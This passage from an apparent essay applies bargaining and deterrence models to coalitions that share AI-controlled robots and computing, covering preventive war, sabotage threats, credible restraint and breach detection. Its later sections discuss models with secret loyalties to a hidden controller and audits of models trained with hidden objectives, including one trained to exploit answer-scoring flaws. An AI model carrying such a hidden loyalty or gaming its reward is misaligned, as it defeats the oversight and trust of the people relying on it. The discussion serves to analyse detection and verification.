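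Cursor seems able to manage without OpenAI. Truell put OpenAI's share of user traffic at about 5 per cent, and an Anthropic co-founder said the company would keep adding computing power for its Claude models in Cursor. International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reports, citing another outlet, that programmers could still use OpenAI's models through their own accounts or Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services. The small share of traffic doesn't prove that the loss is small, since it may include work that the other models do worse. For a military customer, the analyst would need to know which operations would stop and how long a replacement would take.

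A supplier also can't take back what a customer has already learned. Musk admitted in court that his AI company xAI had used the output of OpenAI's models to train its own, a practice called distillation. Ending access prevents further distillation, but xAI keeps the models it has already trained.

The case was commercial, and nobody's coercive capacity depended on it. OpenAI gave 76 days' notice under a contract that courts could enforce. A company supplying a junta might instead cut off one member overnight, or soldiers might force its engineers to keep the service running.

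A reliable supplier could still change the bargain between A, B and C. Suppose C's machines need a hosted model for every mission, and the supplier will stop serving them 76 days after A and B seize them. A and B would have 7.5 each until then. After that the captured machines would stop working, and A, with 5 against B's 4, could expel B. So B would refuse to plot unless it expected to replace the model in time or cared little about what happened after the 76 days. If the weights were stored in the machines, the supplier could withhold only updates, and A and B could keep using the fleet.

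## Checking whether the bargain survives a shift in power

In the last example, B refused to plot because it foresaw that A would become stronger than B after 76 days. Members of an existing coalition can foresee such shifts too. If the defence ministry's engineers were about to make the robots work without credentials, the ministry's partners would have to decide whether to trust the ministry afterwards or act while they still could.

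### How patient the members must be

The reasoning behind Aumann's game of Rowena and Colin gives a condition for any agreement that rests on the threat of retaliation. Suppose a member gets *s* each period while everyone keeps the agreement, *g* in the period when it defects, and *p* in every later period, once its partners retaliate. With a discount factor of δ, keeping the agreement is worth *s*/(1 − δ), and defecting is worth *g* + δ*p*/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that the member keeps the agreement if *s* ≥ (1 − δ)*g* + δ*p*, which is the same as

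δ ≥ (*g* − *s*)/(*g* − *p*).

For Rowena, *s* was 10, *g* was 100 and *p* was 0, which gives the same minimum of 0.9 as before.

Suppose an agency's share of the computing time is worth 4 a year to it. If it cheated, it would get 7 for one year, then 2 a year after its partners retaliated. It keeps the agreement if its discount factor is at least 3/5, or 0.6. If a new AI system lets it earn 3.5 a year without its partners instead of 2, the minimum rises to 3/3.5, or about 0.86. If it could earn more than 4 alone, no amount of patience would be enough. A shift in power can therefore break an agreement even when cheating pays no better than before, because the agency loses less when its partners retaliate.

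The condition assumes that the injured partners survive and can retaliate. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, describes two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can deter the other by threatening to retaliate later, because a dead gunslinger cannot retaliate. In the same way, a defector that eliminates its partners takes the whole prize in every later period. Its *p* is then larger than *s*, and no discount factor satisfies the condition.

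Patience can even make an attack more likely. Suppose a member gets half of a yearly prize of 1. By giving up 0.7 now, it could launch an attack with a 60 per cent chance of winning the whole prize for ever and a 40 per cent chance of losing everything. On average, the attack gains it 0.1 a year. With a discount factor of 0.8, that gain is worth 0.5 today, which is less than 0.7, so the member stays peaceful. If the member is more patient, with a discount factor of 0.9, the gain is worth 1 and it attacks.

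The advantage of striking first can also rule out peace. Suppose each of two members would win with probability 0.6 if it struck first and 0.4 if the other did, and a war would do each of them damage equal to 5 per cent of the prize's value. Each needs at least 55 per cent of the prize to refrain from striking, and no division gives them both that much. If the damage to each were 15 per cent, 45 per cent of the prize would be enough, so an even split would keep the peace.

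Fearon doubts that this problem often causes wars by itself. European leaders in 1914 apparently held extreme views about the advantage of attacking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks such advantages mostly narrow the range of acceptable deals, which makes other disputes harder to settle. AI forces could narrow that range much further if a successful intruder disarms its rival and gains the rival's machines.

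### Why a fast rise can cause a war

A preventive war is a war that one side starts because it expects to become weaker. Fearon's paper, and later Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), explain how such a war can begin even though both sides would prefer a peaceful division and agree on how strong each is.

Suppose North and South share a prize of 1 a year and both have a discount factor of 0.9, so the prize is worth 10 today. A war would destroy a tenth of the prize's value, and the winner would keep the rest, worth 9, forever. North's chance of winning is 0.5 now, so a war this year is worth 4.5 to each side. North's chance will rise next year and then stay at the new level. Each year North proposes a division, and South either accepts it or fights. The order of moves follows Fearon, and the destroyed share of the prize follows Powell.

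If North's chance rises to 0.55, South could get 0.45 × 9, or 4.05, by fighting next year, so North will offer South exactly that much then. That offer is worth 0.9 × 4.05, or about 3.65, to South today. To match the 4.5 that South could get by fighting now, North also has to give it about 0.85 of this year's prize. There is no war, because this is less than the whole prize and North can hand it over.

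If North's chance rises to 0.6, South can expect only 0.4 × 9, or 3.6, next year, which is worth 3.24 today. North would have to give South 1.26 this year, but the year's prize is only 1, so South attacks. The threshold is the chance *q* at which the whole of this year's prize is just enough:

1 + 0.9 × 9 × (1 − *q*) = 4.5, which gives *q* ≈ 0.57.

Even with a rise to 0.6, both sides would gain from splitting the prize evenly for ever, since each would have 5 instead of 4.5. But next year North could demand 64 per cent of the prize, and South would do no better by fighting than by accepting. North can't credibly promise not to demand it. As Fearon stresses, the declining side fights because of the peace it would otherwise have to accept, whether or not it fears a later attack.

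The speed of the rise matters as much as its size. If North's chance went from 0.5 to 0.55 next year and to 0.6 the year after, North would have to give South about 0.85 of the first year's prize and 0.81 of the second year's. Each share is less than the whole prize for that year, so North can offer it and the two stay at peace. More frequent negotiations don't help if the whole rise happens between two of them. If the sides renegotiate every month and have a monthly discount factor of 0.99, North can offer only one month's prize as compensation for a rise that happens within the month. The threshold then falls to about 0.506.

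The threshold also depends on who makes the proposals. In Powell's version the declining side makes them, so South would offer North only what North could get by fighting and keep the rest. South then prefers peace until North's chance of winning passes 0.68. This follows from Powell's general condition for inefficient conflict, which is met when the amount the rising side could secure by force grows by more than the surplus that peace creates. In this example the surplus is 1, the part of the prize that fighting would destroy, and the growth exceeds it once North's chance passes 0.68.

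| What war destroys | Threshold if North makes the proposals | Threshold if South makes the proposals |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the prize | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| A fifth of the prize | 0.58 | 0.83 |

A more destructive war makes peace much easier if South makes the proposals, but hardly any easier if North does, because war would also be worth less to South next year, so North would offer it less.

North has reason to limit its own rise. If its chance of winning a war stays at 0.5 or rises openly to 0.55, North can get 5.5 in total, because South accepts any deal worth 4.5 to it. If North's chance is going to rise to 0.6, South attacks and North gets only 4.5. Fearon notes that a rising state may therefore do better by transferring some of the sources of its new strength to its rival. He sees a parallel in European diplomacy, where states that gained territory were expected to let others make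 compensating gains. But North also has a strong reason for secrecy, because it would get about 6.3 if it could hide its rise to 0.6 until it was complete.

Germany's leaders risked a general war in 1914 partly because they feared Russia's growing army. Russia might have wanted to promise moderation in the Balkans, where its interests conflicted with those of Germany's ally Austria-Hungary, but nobody could have held it to the promise once it was stronger. Fearon doesn't think this fear alone caused the war. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, which suggests they also misjudged its resolve.

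A concession can shift power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede small islands to the Soviet Union, largely because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more, and the two countries went to war. In work that Powell describes, Fearon showed that such disputes need not end in war if each small concession changes the odds of winning only slightly, because the sides can keep adjusting the terms. War becomes possible when one concession changes the odds sharply, as control of a mountain pass might. Partners could hand over AI chips in small lots, but a usable copy of a model's weights might give the recipient a large gain all at once.

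Wars can also start because rivals misjudge each other's strength. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chance of winning at fifty percent. Japan couldn't correct the Russians' mistake without revealing how it planned to fight. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies both of Fearon's explanations to a race for superintelligence and concludes that commitment problems are the greater danger. Better information would not remove commitment problems. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted.

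### Dividing the future before anyone has won it

Partners might avoid a preventive war by agreeing on shares before they know who will pull ahead. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers two great powers, such as the United States and China, that each control 10 units of resources. Without a deal, one of them will gain a decisive advantage and control 10,000 units, while the other falls to 1. With a deal, each will control 5,000.

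Forethought assumes that both powers have logarithmic utility, meaning they value every tenfold increase in resources equally. Going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 1,000 to 10,000. On this scale, 10,000 units have a utility of 4 and 1 unit has a utility of 0. An even gamble between the two has an expected utility of 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. Both powers would therefore gladly accept a guaranteed 5,000 units over the gamble.

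A power with a chance *q* of winning expects a utility of 4*q* without a deal. An equal share has a utility of about 3.7, so a side whose chance passes about 92 per cent expects more without a deal than from an even split. Both sides could still accept a lopsided deal, but the range of such deals shrinks as that chance rises.

| Stronger side's chance of winning | Least it would accept | Least the weaker side would accept | Units left to negotiate over |
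|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90 per cent | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95 per cent | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 |
| 99 per cent | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

These results depend heavily on logarithmic utility. If a power values every unit equally, an even gamble is worth 5,000.5 units to it, half a unit more than its share under the deal, so it is nearly indifferent between the two. Whichever side pulls ahead then has a clear reason to refuse the deal. If the struggle for dominance destroyed a tenth of the winner's resources, the even split would hold until one side's chance of winning reached about 56 per cent.

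Whether the even split holds also depends on how much the loser would keep. With logarithmic utility but 1,000 units left for the loser instead of 1, the split would fail once one side's chance of winning reached about 70 per cent. A government that mainly wants to survive may be willing to give up a great deal for safety, but one that wants to spread its ideology as far as possible may be much closer to valuing every unit equally.

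Forethought argues that the powers should make such a deal early. Suppose each has an even chance of winning today, and both expect that within a year one of them will have a 90 per cent chance, though neither knows which. They have 9,800 units to negotiate over today but will have only 6,016 if they wait until next year. Even if one side is ahead and wants to hold out for better terms, the other can offer it a larger share to settle now.

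An early signature doesn't solve the commitment problem, though. Once a power is confident that it could take nearly everything, it gains by breaking the deal, and it would have little reason to fear sanctions or a bad reputation afterwards. One of Forethought's proposals is that the two powers grow in step and retaliate against small breaches. This could work under three conditions:

1. Each side can observe the other's resources and strategic capabilities well enough.
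2. Their growth is balanced, so that no single act of defection can be decisive.
3. Both are patient enough to value future cooperation.

All three affect the repeated-game condition. A defector that escapes notice collects *g* for several periods instead of one. A decisive defection makes *p* larger than *s*, and an impatient power's δ is too low. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty addressed the risk of decisive defection by limiting defences against nuclear missiles. Both superpowers remained vulnerable to retaliation, so each had less to gain from breaking the agreement.

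Forethought worries that this balance could be too fragile, because a power might secretly build the technology it needs to break away. Both sides would also rely on largely untested monitoring. They could instead agree on terms for a limited time. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959, for instance, provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would prove. But whichever side is stronger when an agreement expires will get better terms. If both powers foresee this, they may start racing well before the agreement expires, and the original deal may collapse. Forethought also considers AI systems built to enforce a deal, which leaders might find too strange to trust. It is fairly unsure whether a deal between great powers could hold, but is more hopeful than not.

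Another objection is that leaders would divide vast resources before they understood what those resources were worth or how their own values might change. Forethought cites Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost at once for trivial sums, and a small number of insiders ended up with much of the wealth.

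To limit the damage from such mistakes, Forethought suggests capping the share of future resources that anyone can commit, perhaps at 10 per cent. The parties could also agree to cancel a deal if a future AI model judged that they had made it unwisely. These safeguards are mainly for deals between individuals. Between great powers, a right to cancel could give whichever side had pulled ahead an excuse to leave.

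### Threatening to sabotage a bid for dominance

A declining state may be able to stop its rival's AI project without going to war. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a standoff in which a state that tries to dominate the others through AI can expect them to sabotage its project, so it has reason not to try. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. It presents MAIM as a situation that may soon exist, not as a call to attack other countries' AI facilities. States already have the means, including cyber attacks, and the incentive to threaten sabotage, and the paper proposes turning these threats into a stable system of deterrence.

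*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also says that such a regime may arise by default. It describes an escalation ladder that starts with cyber attacks and corrupting models and could end with destroying data centres or chip supply chains. States might climb this ladder, or the threat alone might persuade them to restrain their own projects. The regime is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and sabotage it. Governments could improve both abilities if necessary.

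A weakness in either ability can make deterrence fail. In the earlier example, a successful secret rise to 0.6 would gain North about 0.8, and South would lose the same amount. Suppose North puts 0.3 into the project and loses it if South stops the project. North will be deterred only if South has at least a 63 per cent chance of stopping it. If South would detect the project 80 per cent of the time and could then disable it 80 per cent of the time, its overall chance is 64 per cent, barely enough. If either figure fell to 70 per cent, the overall chance would be 56 per cent and North would go ahead.

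South must also be willing to carry out its threat. An 80 per cent chance of preventing a loss of 0.8 is worth about 0.65, so South has no reason to attack the project if it would lose more than that from the attack and any retaliation by North. South might therefore be willing to launch a cyber attack but not a missile strike on a nuclear-armed state's data centre.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that MAIM can deter governments only if the key decision-makers already believe in it. A government that hasn't understood which projects its rivals will attack could accidentally provoke an attack, and the conflict might escalate to nuclear war. Deterrence is also likely to be temporary, because hardware and algorithms will probably keep improving. As projects need less computing power, they may become easier to hide and harder to disable.

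A standoff that lasted for years might create other dangers. Each state would want AI systems that strongly favoured it and policed its rivals, and *Against racing to AGI* warns that building such systems could make misaligned, power-seeking AI more likely. It also asks whether MAIM would concentrate power within states and so help a small group take over. However, it acknowledges that an unrestrained AI race also increases the risk of escalation. Whether sabotage threats are better than the alternative therefore depends partly on whether the states could agree on anything else.

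### Making a promise of restraint credible

A leading state could also try to convince its rivals that it won't use its advantage against them. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could credibly promise not to threaten other countries' survival, even if powerful AI made this easy. Their aim is to protect the United States from a preventive attack. They note that a decisive advantage may be technically impossible, but that an adversary that feared one might attack anyway.

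In their model, a state is on its way to a decisive advantage, and its rival doesn't know whether it is restrained or aggressive. The state sends a signal, and the rival decides whether to start a preventive war. Suppose each side would lose 20 in a war, and an aggressive state would gain 100 from using its advantage. A restrained state would spend up to 20 on a signal that prevented the war. An aggressive state would spend up to 120, since it would avoid the war and also gain the 100. Spending money up front therefore can't show the rival that a state is restrained.

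A penalty for breaking the promise can do more. If it is greater than 100, even an aggressive state does better by keeping its word, so the rival can rely on the promise without knowing which type of state it faces. Patell and Guest compare four types of signal, which differ in when the state bears the loss and whether its later behaviour affects that loss.

| Signal | When the state pays | Example | Can it restrain an aggressive state? |
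|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge | Yes, if the penalty exceeds the gain from aggression |
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | The expense of mobilizing troops | No |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | The upkeep of a foreign base | No |
| Reducible cost | At once, with some or all of it returned if it keeps the promise | Assets in the hands of a third party | Yes, if what it would forfeit exceeds the gain |

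The expected shift in power makes it hard to find a penalty large enough to deter cheating. American voters might not punish a president who broke a promise to an adversary and won, and other governments would have little leverage over a state that no longer needed them. A sum that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country whose economy had grown many times over with AI. A new president may also want different things, and that much power might tempt even leaders who made the promise sincerely.

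Some measures are possible with existing institutions. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that set out for developers how its AI systems should behave. Congress could demand a say before any first strike, but the law would need to cover attacks by AI systems, which might involve no soldiers and be over within hours. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were expected to last, more than a week. Patell and Guest warn that new rules for AI weapons could alarm rivals by suggesting that such weapons were close.

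A stronger promise would make aggression impossible instead of just harmful to the aggressor. The United States could build only AI systems that lacked the dangerous capabilities or reliably refused to use them against other countries. Developers can't yet guarantee such refusals, and anyone with access to a system's weights can cheaply remove them. Rivals would also have to rule out a secret second system. Even a system that refused every military request might help invent something that others could turn into a weapon, or help train a successor without the same limits.

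Patell and Guest also explore more speculative mechanisms, which would probably need technical breakthroughs and which they think the United States is very unlikely to accept today. One is escrow, in which a third party holds assets that the United States would forfeit if it broke its promise. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked anyone. The chips would remain useful while held there, so they could stay indefinitely and nobody would have to decide when to return them. But they might not be valuable enough to deter an aggressive state, which might also try to recapture them when it attacked.

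The defence ministry could offer its partners something similar by storing the robots' spare batteries with the interior ministry. If the defence ministry then turned on its partners, the robots would stop working once their current charge ran out. The promise would be credible only if the defence ministry could neither win before then nor capture the batteries in its first attack.

Another device, which Patell and Guest call an active shield, is a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. It would have to be hard to fool, since its owner might fake an attack to unlock it and an enemy might hide a real one to keep it locked. Limiting where a weapon can operate would be simpler, because the weapon would need to determine only its own location. Neither restriction would reassure rivals much unless it covered a large part of the arsenal and they could check that no unrestricted weapons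 existed.

A state could also arrange for its own assets to shut down if it struck first, for instance with a switch that cuts power to its military data centres. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal had a partly similar mechanism: after a complaint, United Nations sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to continue the relief. An automatic switch gives enemies a reason to fake the evidence that triggers it. If the state can override the switch to prevent false triggers, it can also override it when it does strike first.

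These devices may not have to work perfectly, because rivals will rarely be certain of the danger. Suppose a rival would lose 200 if the leading state used a decisive advantage against it, and 20 if it fought a preventive war. It attacks if it thinks the chance of the larger loss is above 10 per cent. Suppose it sees a 50 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the leading state would then get it, and a 50 per cent chance that the state would then use it aggressively. The overall chance is 12.5 per cent, so the rival attacks. If signals of restraint lower only the last figure, to 30 per cent, the overall chance falls to 7.5 per cent and the rival stays at peace.

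## Checking whether a breach would be noticed and answered in time

Coalition members have to judge what a partner is doing now as well as what it may do later. If the interior ministry secretly ran its own jobs on the shared machines at night, the other two agencies might notice slower computing or a higher electricity bill. Either sign could have an innocent cause, so the agencies would have to decide whether to act on it.

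Svolik's *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (2009) models this problem for a dictator and his allies. In each round, the dictator decides whether to take more power than they agreed on. The allies then see an imperfect sign of what he did and decide whether to rebel. If he takes more power and survives, he begins the next round stronger.

### A grab that the allies can only partly see

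A simplified version with invented numbers shows the effect of imperfect warnings. The ruler and his allies share a prize of 10 equally. If he makes a grab and nobody responds, he has 6 and they have 4. A rebellion destroys 1 and gives each side an even chance of winning the other 9, so each can expect 4.5 on average. The allies get a warning in 80 per cent of the rounds in which he makes a grab, but also in 20 per cent of those in which he doesn't.

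Allies who were sure of a grab would rebel, because rebelling would give them 4.5 and accepting the grab would give them 4. If they were sure he was innocent, they would not rebel and would keep their 5. Rebelling therefore gains them 0.5 if he is guilty and loses them 0.5 if he is innocent, so they rebel when they think he is more likely guilty than not.

In equilibrium, the ruler grabs in 20 per cent of rounds, which makes exactly half of the warnings true. If he never grabbed, every warning would be false, the allies would ignore them all, and he could then grab safely. The allies rebel after about 91 per cent of warnings, just often enough that grabbing gains him nothing on average. Rebellions break out in 29 per cent of rounds, and half of them are against a ruler who kept to the terms. About 27 per cent of his grabs meet no rebellion.

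The game also has a worse equilibrium, in which the allies expect a grab and rebel without waiting for a warning. This is the only equilibrium if the warnings are too unreliable. With false alarms still at 20 per cent, that happens when the allies detect fewer than 73 per cent of grabs. The ruler would then attempt a grab even if every warning led to a rebellion, and the allies, knowing this, would rebel at once.

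### How a ruler escapes his allies' threat

Suppose each unanswered grab moves another unit to the ruler and also makes a rebellion less likely to succeed.

| Unanswered grabs so far | Allies' share now | Their share after another grab | Chance that a rebellion succeeds | What rebelling is worth to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 4 | 50 per cent | 4.5 |
| One | 4 | 3 | 40 per cent | 3.6 |
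| Two | 3 | 2 | 20 per cent | 1.8 |

After one unanswered power grab, the allies would still rebel if they were sure of a second, but after two, they would do better to accept a third than to fight, even if they had proof of it. *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* calls a dictatorship "contested" while the allies can still threaten the ruler, and "established" once they no longer can. As Gehlbach and colleagues summarize the model, imperfect information and the lack of binding promises together let the dictator take power from his supporters, possibly until he rules alone.

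The table treats each grab as the last. Allies who looked further ahead would resist the first one harder, since it brings them closer to being unable to resist at all. They also have to agree on who rebels first. Suppose any one ally could start a successful rebellion, but the ally that starts it loses 30 per cent of what the rebellion would save it. Each ally then waits unless it thinks there is at least a 30 per cent chance that nobody else will start one. If they all reason alike, the chance that no one rebels is 9 per cent with two allies, 16 per cent with three and 26 per cent with ten.

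Allies often do act. Svolik counts 205 removals by insiders from 1946 to 2008, though Egorov and Sonin date the same count to 1945–2002 and call all the removals coups. Svolik also found, as Gehlbach and colleagues report, that about two thirds of all changes of leader in dictatorships from 1946 to 2008 broke official rules or established conventions. Almost half involved the military, and about a third involved open violence.

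These figures are consistent with the model, but they are a weak test of it. A ruler whom nobody could threaten any more would often die in office, and so would not appear in Svolik's count of removals. The figures also don't show how many of the removed leaders had broken a bargain with their allies, or how many power grabs went unnoticed.

### Supporters who can compare notes

A ruler who wants help has to promise rewards for it, and afterwards he is tempted to withhold them. Myerson (2008) argues in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* that a leader whom no third party can judge can credibly recruit only limited support, and that he does better by organizing his supporters into a court that could bring him down.

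Suppose a ruler has ten supporters and will face a challenger next year. Surviving is worth 100 to him. His chance of surviving is 90 per cent with all ten supporters, 87 per cent with nine and 10 per cent with none. If he cheats one supporter and the others never hear of it, his chance falls by three points, a loss worth 3 to him. He will therefore cheat any supporter to whom he owes more than 3, so no sensible supporter will work for a promise of more than 3.

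If the supporters talk to one another and all leave when he cheats one of them, he loses 80. He can now credibly owe each of them up to 8, because cheating all ten would save him at most 80. If he owes each supporter 6, even a 4 per cent chance that the others all find out and leave is about enough to deter him from cheating just one.

Nine supporters who have been paid may still abandon a ruler who did not pay the tenth. Each has reason to leave if they expect the others to leave, because a ruler without supporters will probably lose. The court lets them form that expectation together. It also lets a supporter with a grudge make a false accusation, so the members need a way to check complaints.

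Boix and Svolik argue in their 2013 article *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* that parties, legislatures and advisory councils help dictators and their allies share power, because regular meetings and shared rules make a breach harder to hide. In the example with the prize of 10, suppose a council raises the share of grabs detected from 80 to 95 per cent and cuts false alarms from 20 to 5 per cent. The ruler then grabs in 5 per cent of rounds instead of 20, and rebellions fall from 29 to about 7 per cent. Both sides gain on average, which may be why some dictators accept a council that watches them.

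The council is useless after two power grabs go unanswered. Boix and Svolik likewise expect institutions to fail when one side is so strong that its allies can't credibly threaten to rebel.

Automation could produce that imbalance even without a power grab. If robots gave Myerson's ruler an 85 per cent chance of surviving with no supporters, losing all ten would lower his chance of survival by only 5 percentage points. He could then credibly owe each of them only 0.5. The court might still meet, but it could protect only very small promises.

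### What partners can count

Some breaches involving AI are easier to see than others. Partners can count the robots in a depot and the chips in a data centre, but they have to infer what a model can do and whom it will obey from its behaviour and training.

| Question | What an inspection can establish | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips does a partner have? | The number at the sites it opens | Chips anywhere else |
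| How many robots? | Their number and condition | Whose orders they will follow |
| What can its model do? | At least what the model did in the tests | What it could do with more training or better instructions |
| Whom does its model obey? | Whose orders it followed in the tests | Its conduct in situations that nobody tested |

Even the physical checks are at an early stage. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies six largely independent ways to verify how states use large numbers of AI chips. These include security features built into the chips, separate monitoring devices, and measures that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. Engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies. Six independent checks that each caught 30 per cent of breaches would together catch 88 per cent. But if all six relied on the same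 list of declared sites, they could all miss a breach at a site left off the list.

Because training methods keep improving, an agency could also show its partners an accurate inventory of its chips and still have a much stronger model than they assumed.

Tests of behaviour support only limited conclusions. If a model would disobey its apparent controller in 1 per cent of situations like the tested ones, there is about a 5 per cent chance that 300 independent tests would all miss it. So 300 clean results are fairly good evidence against ordinary disobedience. They are much weaker evidence about a coup, which may not resemble any of the tested situations.

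### Force that answers to somebody else

This weakness matters most when a system has a secret loyalty, because the partners then overestimate the apparent controller's strength and underestimate the real controller's.

In the stable coalition with powers of 3, 4 and 5, Four would need more than 8 units of its own to overpower both partners, so it would have to more than double its force without anyone noticing. But if some of Five's machines secretly obeyed Four, just over 2 units of them would be enough. With 2.1, Four would really have 6.1 against its partners' combined 5.9. An inspector who counted every machine in all three depots would still report 3, 4 and 5 and conclude that the coalition was safe.

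The machines may secretly obey someone who is not a member. If slightly more than half of each partner's force obeyed an executive at the company that built the machines, the executive could overpower all three partners, even though none of them had cheated. The partners might also blame the wrong member. If Five's machines attacked Three on Four's orders, Three would probably retaliate against Five first.

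Suspicion does damage even when the machines are loyal. A member who doubts its own machines will hesitate to threaten anyone with them, and its partners may notice the hesitation. In the earlier example, the allies needed a rebellion to succeed at least 44 per cent of the time before they would answer a known first grab. If a rebellion had a 50 per cent chance of success with loyal machines and no chance with disloyal ones, a 12 per cent doubt about the machines' loyalty would stop them.

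### What audits have found so far

Researchers can study detection by training a model with a hidden aim and asking others to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model trained to exploit flaws in the systems developers use to score answers. Four teams who didn't know the aim then investigated the model. Three found it, using the training data, the model's behaviour and its internal workings. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions and read its replies, didn't find it.

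This shows that auditors can sometimes discover a hidden aim, but the audit covered only one model, and that model did have one. A clean report on an unknown model is harder to interpret, because the auditors may have missed a hidden aim or there may have been none to find.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) covers more cases, with 56 models that each have one of 14 planted behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and don't disclose it when asked directly. An AI investigator's success in auditing them varied widely with how the researchers had trained in the behaviour. A detection rate measured on one kind of planted loyalty may therefore be a poor guide to the rate for another, particularly one that a capable adversary designed.

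How much a clean audit should reassure partners depends on how often auditors miss a secret loyalty. Suppose partners think there is a 10 per cent chance that a fleet has one. If an audit would detect it 75 per cent of the time and never raised a false alarm, a clean result would lower that chance to about 2.7 per cent. If the detection rate were only 25 per cent, the chance would still be about 7.7 per cent. Partners whose survival depends on the fleet might find even 2.7 per cent too high.

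Auditors will probably learn more if they can examine a model's weights and training data, but the weights are also what a rival would most like to copy. An agency with nothing to hide might therefore reasonably refuse to give its partners the weights. The partners could instead use auditors whom they all trust. These auditors would need to examine the model that the robots actually run and repeat the work after each update.

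### Whether the answer comes in time

A breach becomes dangerous once the partners can no longer reverse it. Suppose they have a 20 per cent chance of detecting it each month, independently of earlier months, and need two months to respond. If the breach takes twelve months to become irreversible, they must detect it within the first ten to stop it. The chance that they miss it in all ten is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 0.11, so the chance that they detect it in time is about 0.89. If the breach takes only three months, they have one month to detect it, and the chance falls to 0.20.

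In general, with a monthly detection chance *p*, a breach that takes *T* months and a response that takes *R*, the probability is

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*T* − *R*),

provided that *T* is greater than *R*. If it isn't, no amount of monitoring will help.

| Monthly chance of detection | Months needed to respond | Twelve-month breach caught in time | Three-month breach caught in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.20 |
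| 0.4 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.64 |

The partners are already fairly safe against the slow, twelve-month breach, so improvements add little. Against the fast, three-month breach, halving the response time helps almost as much as doubling the chance of detection. AI could turn a slow breach into a fast one if it let a member build robots or train a stronger model in a quarter of the time. If the partners need to catch 73 per cent of breaches to deter them, as in the example of the ruler and his allies, they could deter the twelve-month breach but could not deter the three-month one even with both improvements.

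The assumption that every month brings a fresh chance of catching a breach is optimistic. Suppose monitoring has a 40 per cent chance each month of catching any given breach in one half of all possible breaches, and no chance of catching those in the other half. The average monthly chance for a new breach is still 20 per cent, but the partners would have only about a 50 per cent chance of catching a twelve-month breach in time. A secret loyalty may well be one of the breaches that longer monitoring doesn't reveal, since the machines could behave normally for years.

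False alarms also slow the response. If honest conduct sets off an alarm in 2 per cent of months, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 22 per cent. Partners who believe breaches are rare will rightly want to investigate before they retaliate. But if an investigation adds a month, the response takes three months instead of two, and the chance of stopping a three-month breach falls from 20 per cent to zero. Partners could avoid this delay by agreeing in advance on a mild, reversible step to take at once, such as pausing the suspect's share of the computing time while they investigate.

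### Who receives the reports

AI could improve these odds by reading equipment logs, comparing inventories with power use and checking far more records than human inspectors could. If all members receive the results, there are fewer power grabs and fewer rebellions over false alarms, as with the council.

A ruler could turn the same tools on his allies. In the example with the prize of 10, suppose AI monitoring lets the allies detect every grab, but also lets the ruler discover some of their plans to rebel, so that a rebellion succeeds 40 per cent of the time instead of 50. Rebelling is then worth 3.6 to them, less than the 4 they would keep after a first grab, so they would detect the breach but not respond. Myerson's court would also work less well, because supporters who expect the ruler to read their messages may never tell one another that he has cheated them.

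Watching the allies closely would also help a ruler divide them. Gehlbach and colleagues describe a model in which a ruler threatens to take revenue from any group that opposes him and give it to those that support him. Because the threat is credible to every group, none opposes him and he keeps the revenue. Such a ruler needs to know who is wavering. According to Egorov and Sonin, dictators nearly always end up poorly informed, surrounded by loyal but incompetent subordinates. AI surveillance might give them better information without requiring them to trust more competent people.

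A ruler can benefit from controlling the monitoring system even when everybody knows that its reports are biased. Egorov and Sonin present a model of censorship in which a leader chooses in advance how the public will learn whether he is strong. The model is about citizens, but it also applies to allies who want to know whether a ruler has kept his terms. Suppose the allies think there is a 40 per cent chance that he has, but will support him only if they think the chance is at least 50 per cent. They will then rebel if they receive no report.

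Suppose the ruler designs the monitor so that it always clears him when he has complied and clears him two thirds of the time when he hasn't. Out of 100 cases, it clears him in 40 where he complied and 40 where he didn't. The allies know how the monitor works, but a favourable report still raises their estimate that he complied to exactly 50 per cent, so they support him. He survives in 80 cases instead of none. In the model, he can also alter some reports afterwards without changing this result, unless he can do it more than two thirds of the time, when favourable reports stop persuading the allies.

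The interior ministry runs the data centre that holds the records of who used the three agencies' shared machines. Its partners would learn about its night-time jobs only if they received those records directly or had their own meter on the power supply.

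## Bargains in which AI systems are themselves parties

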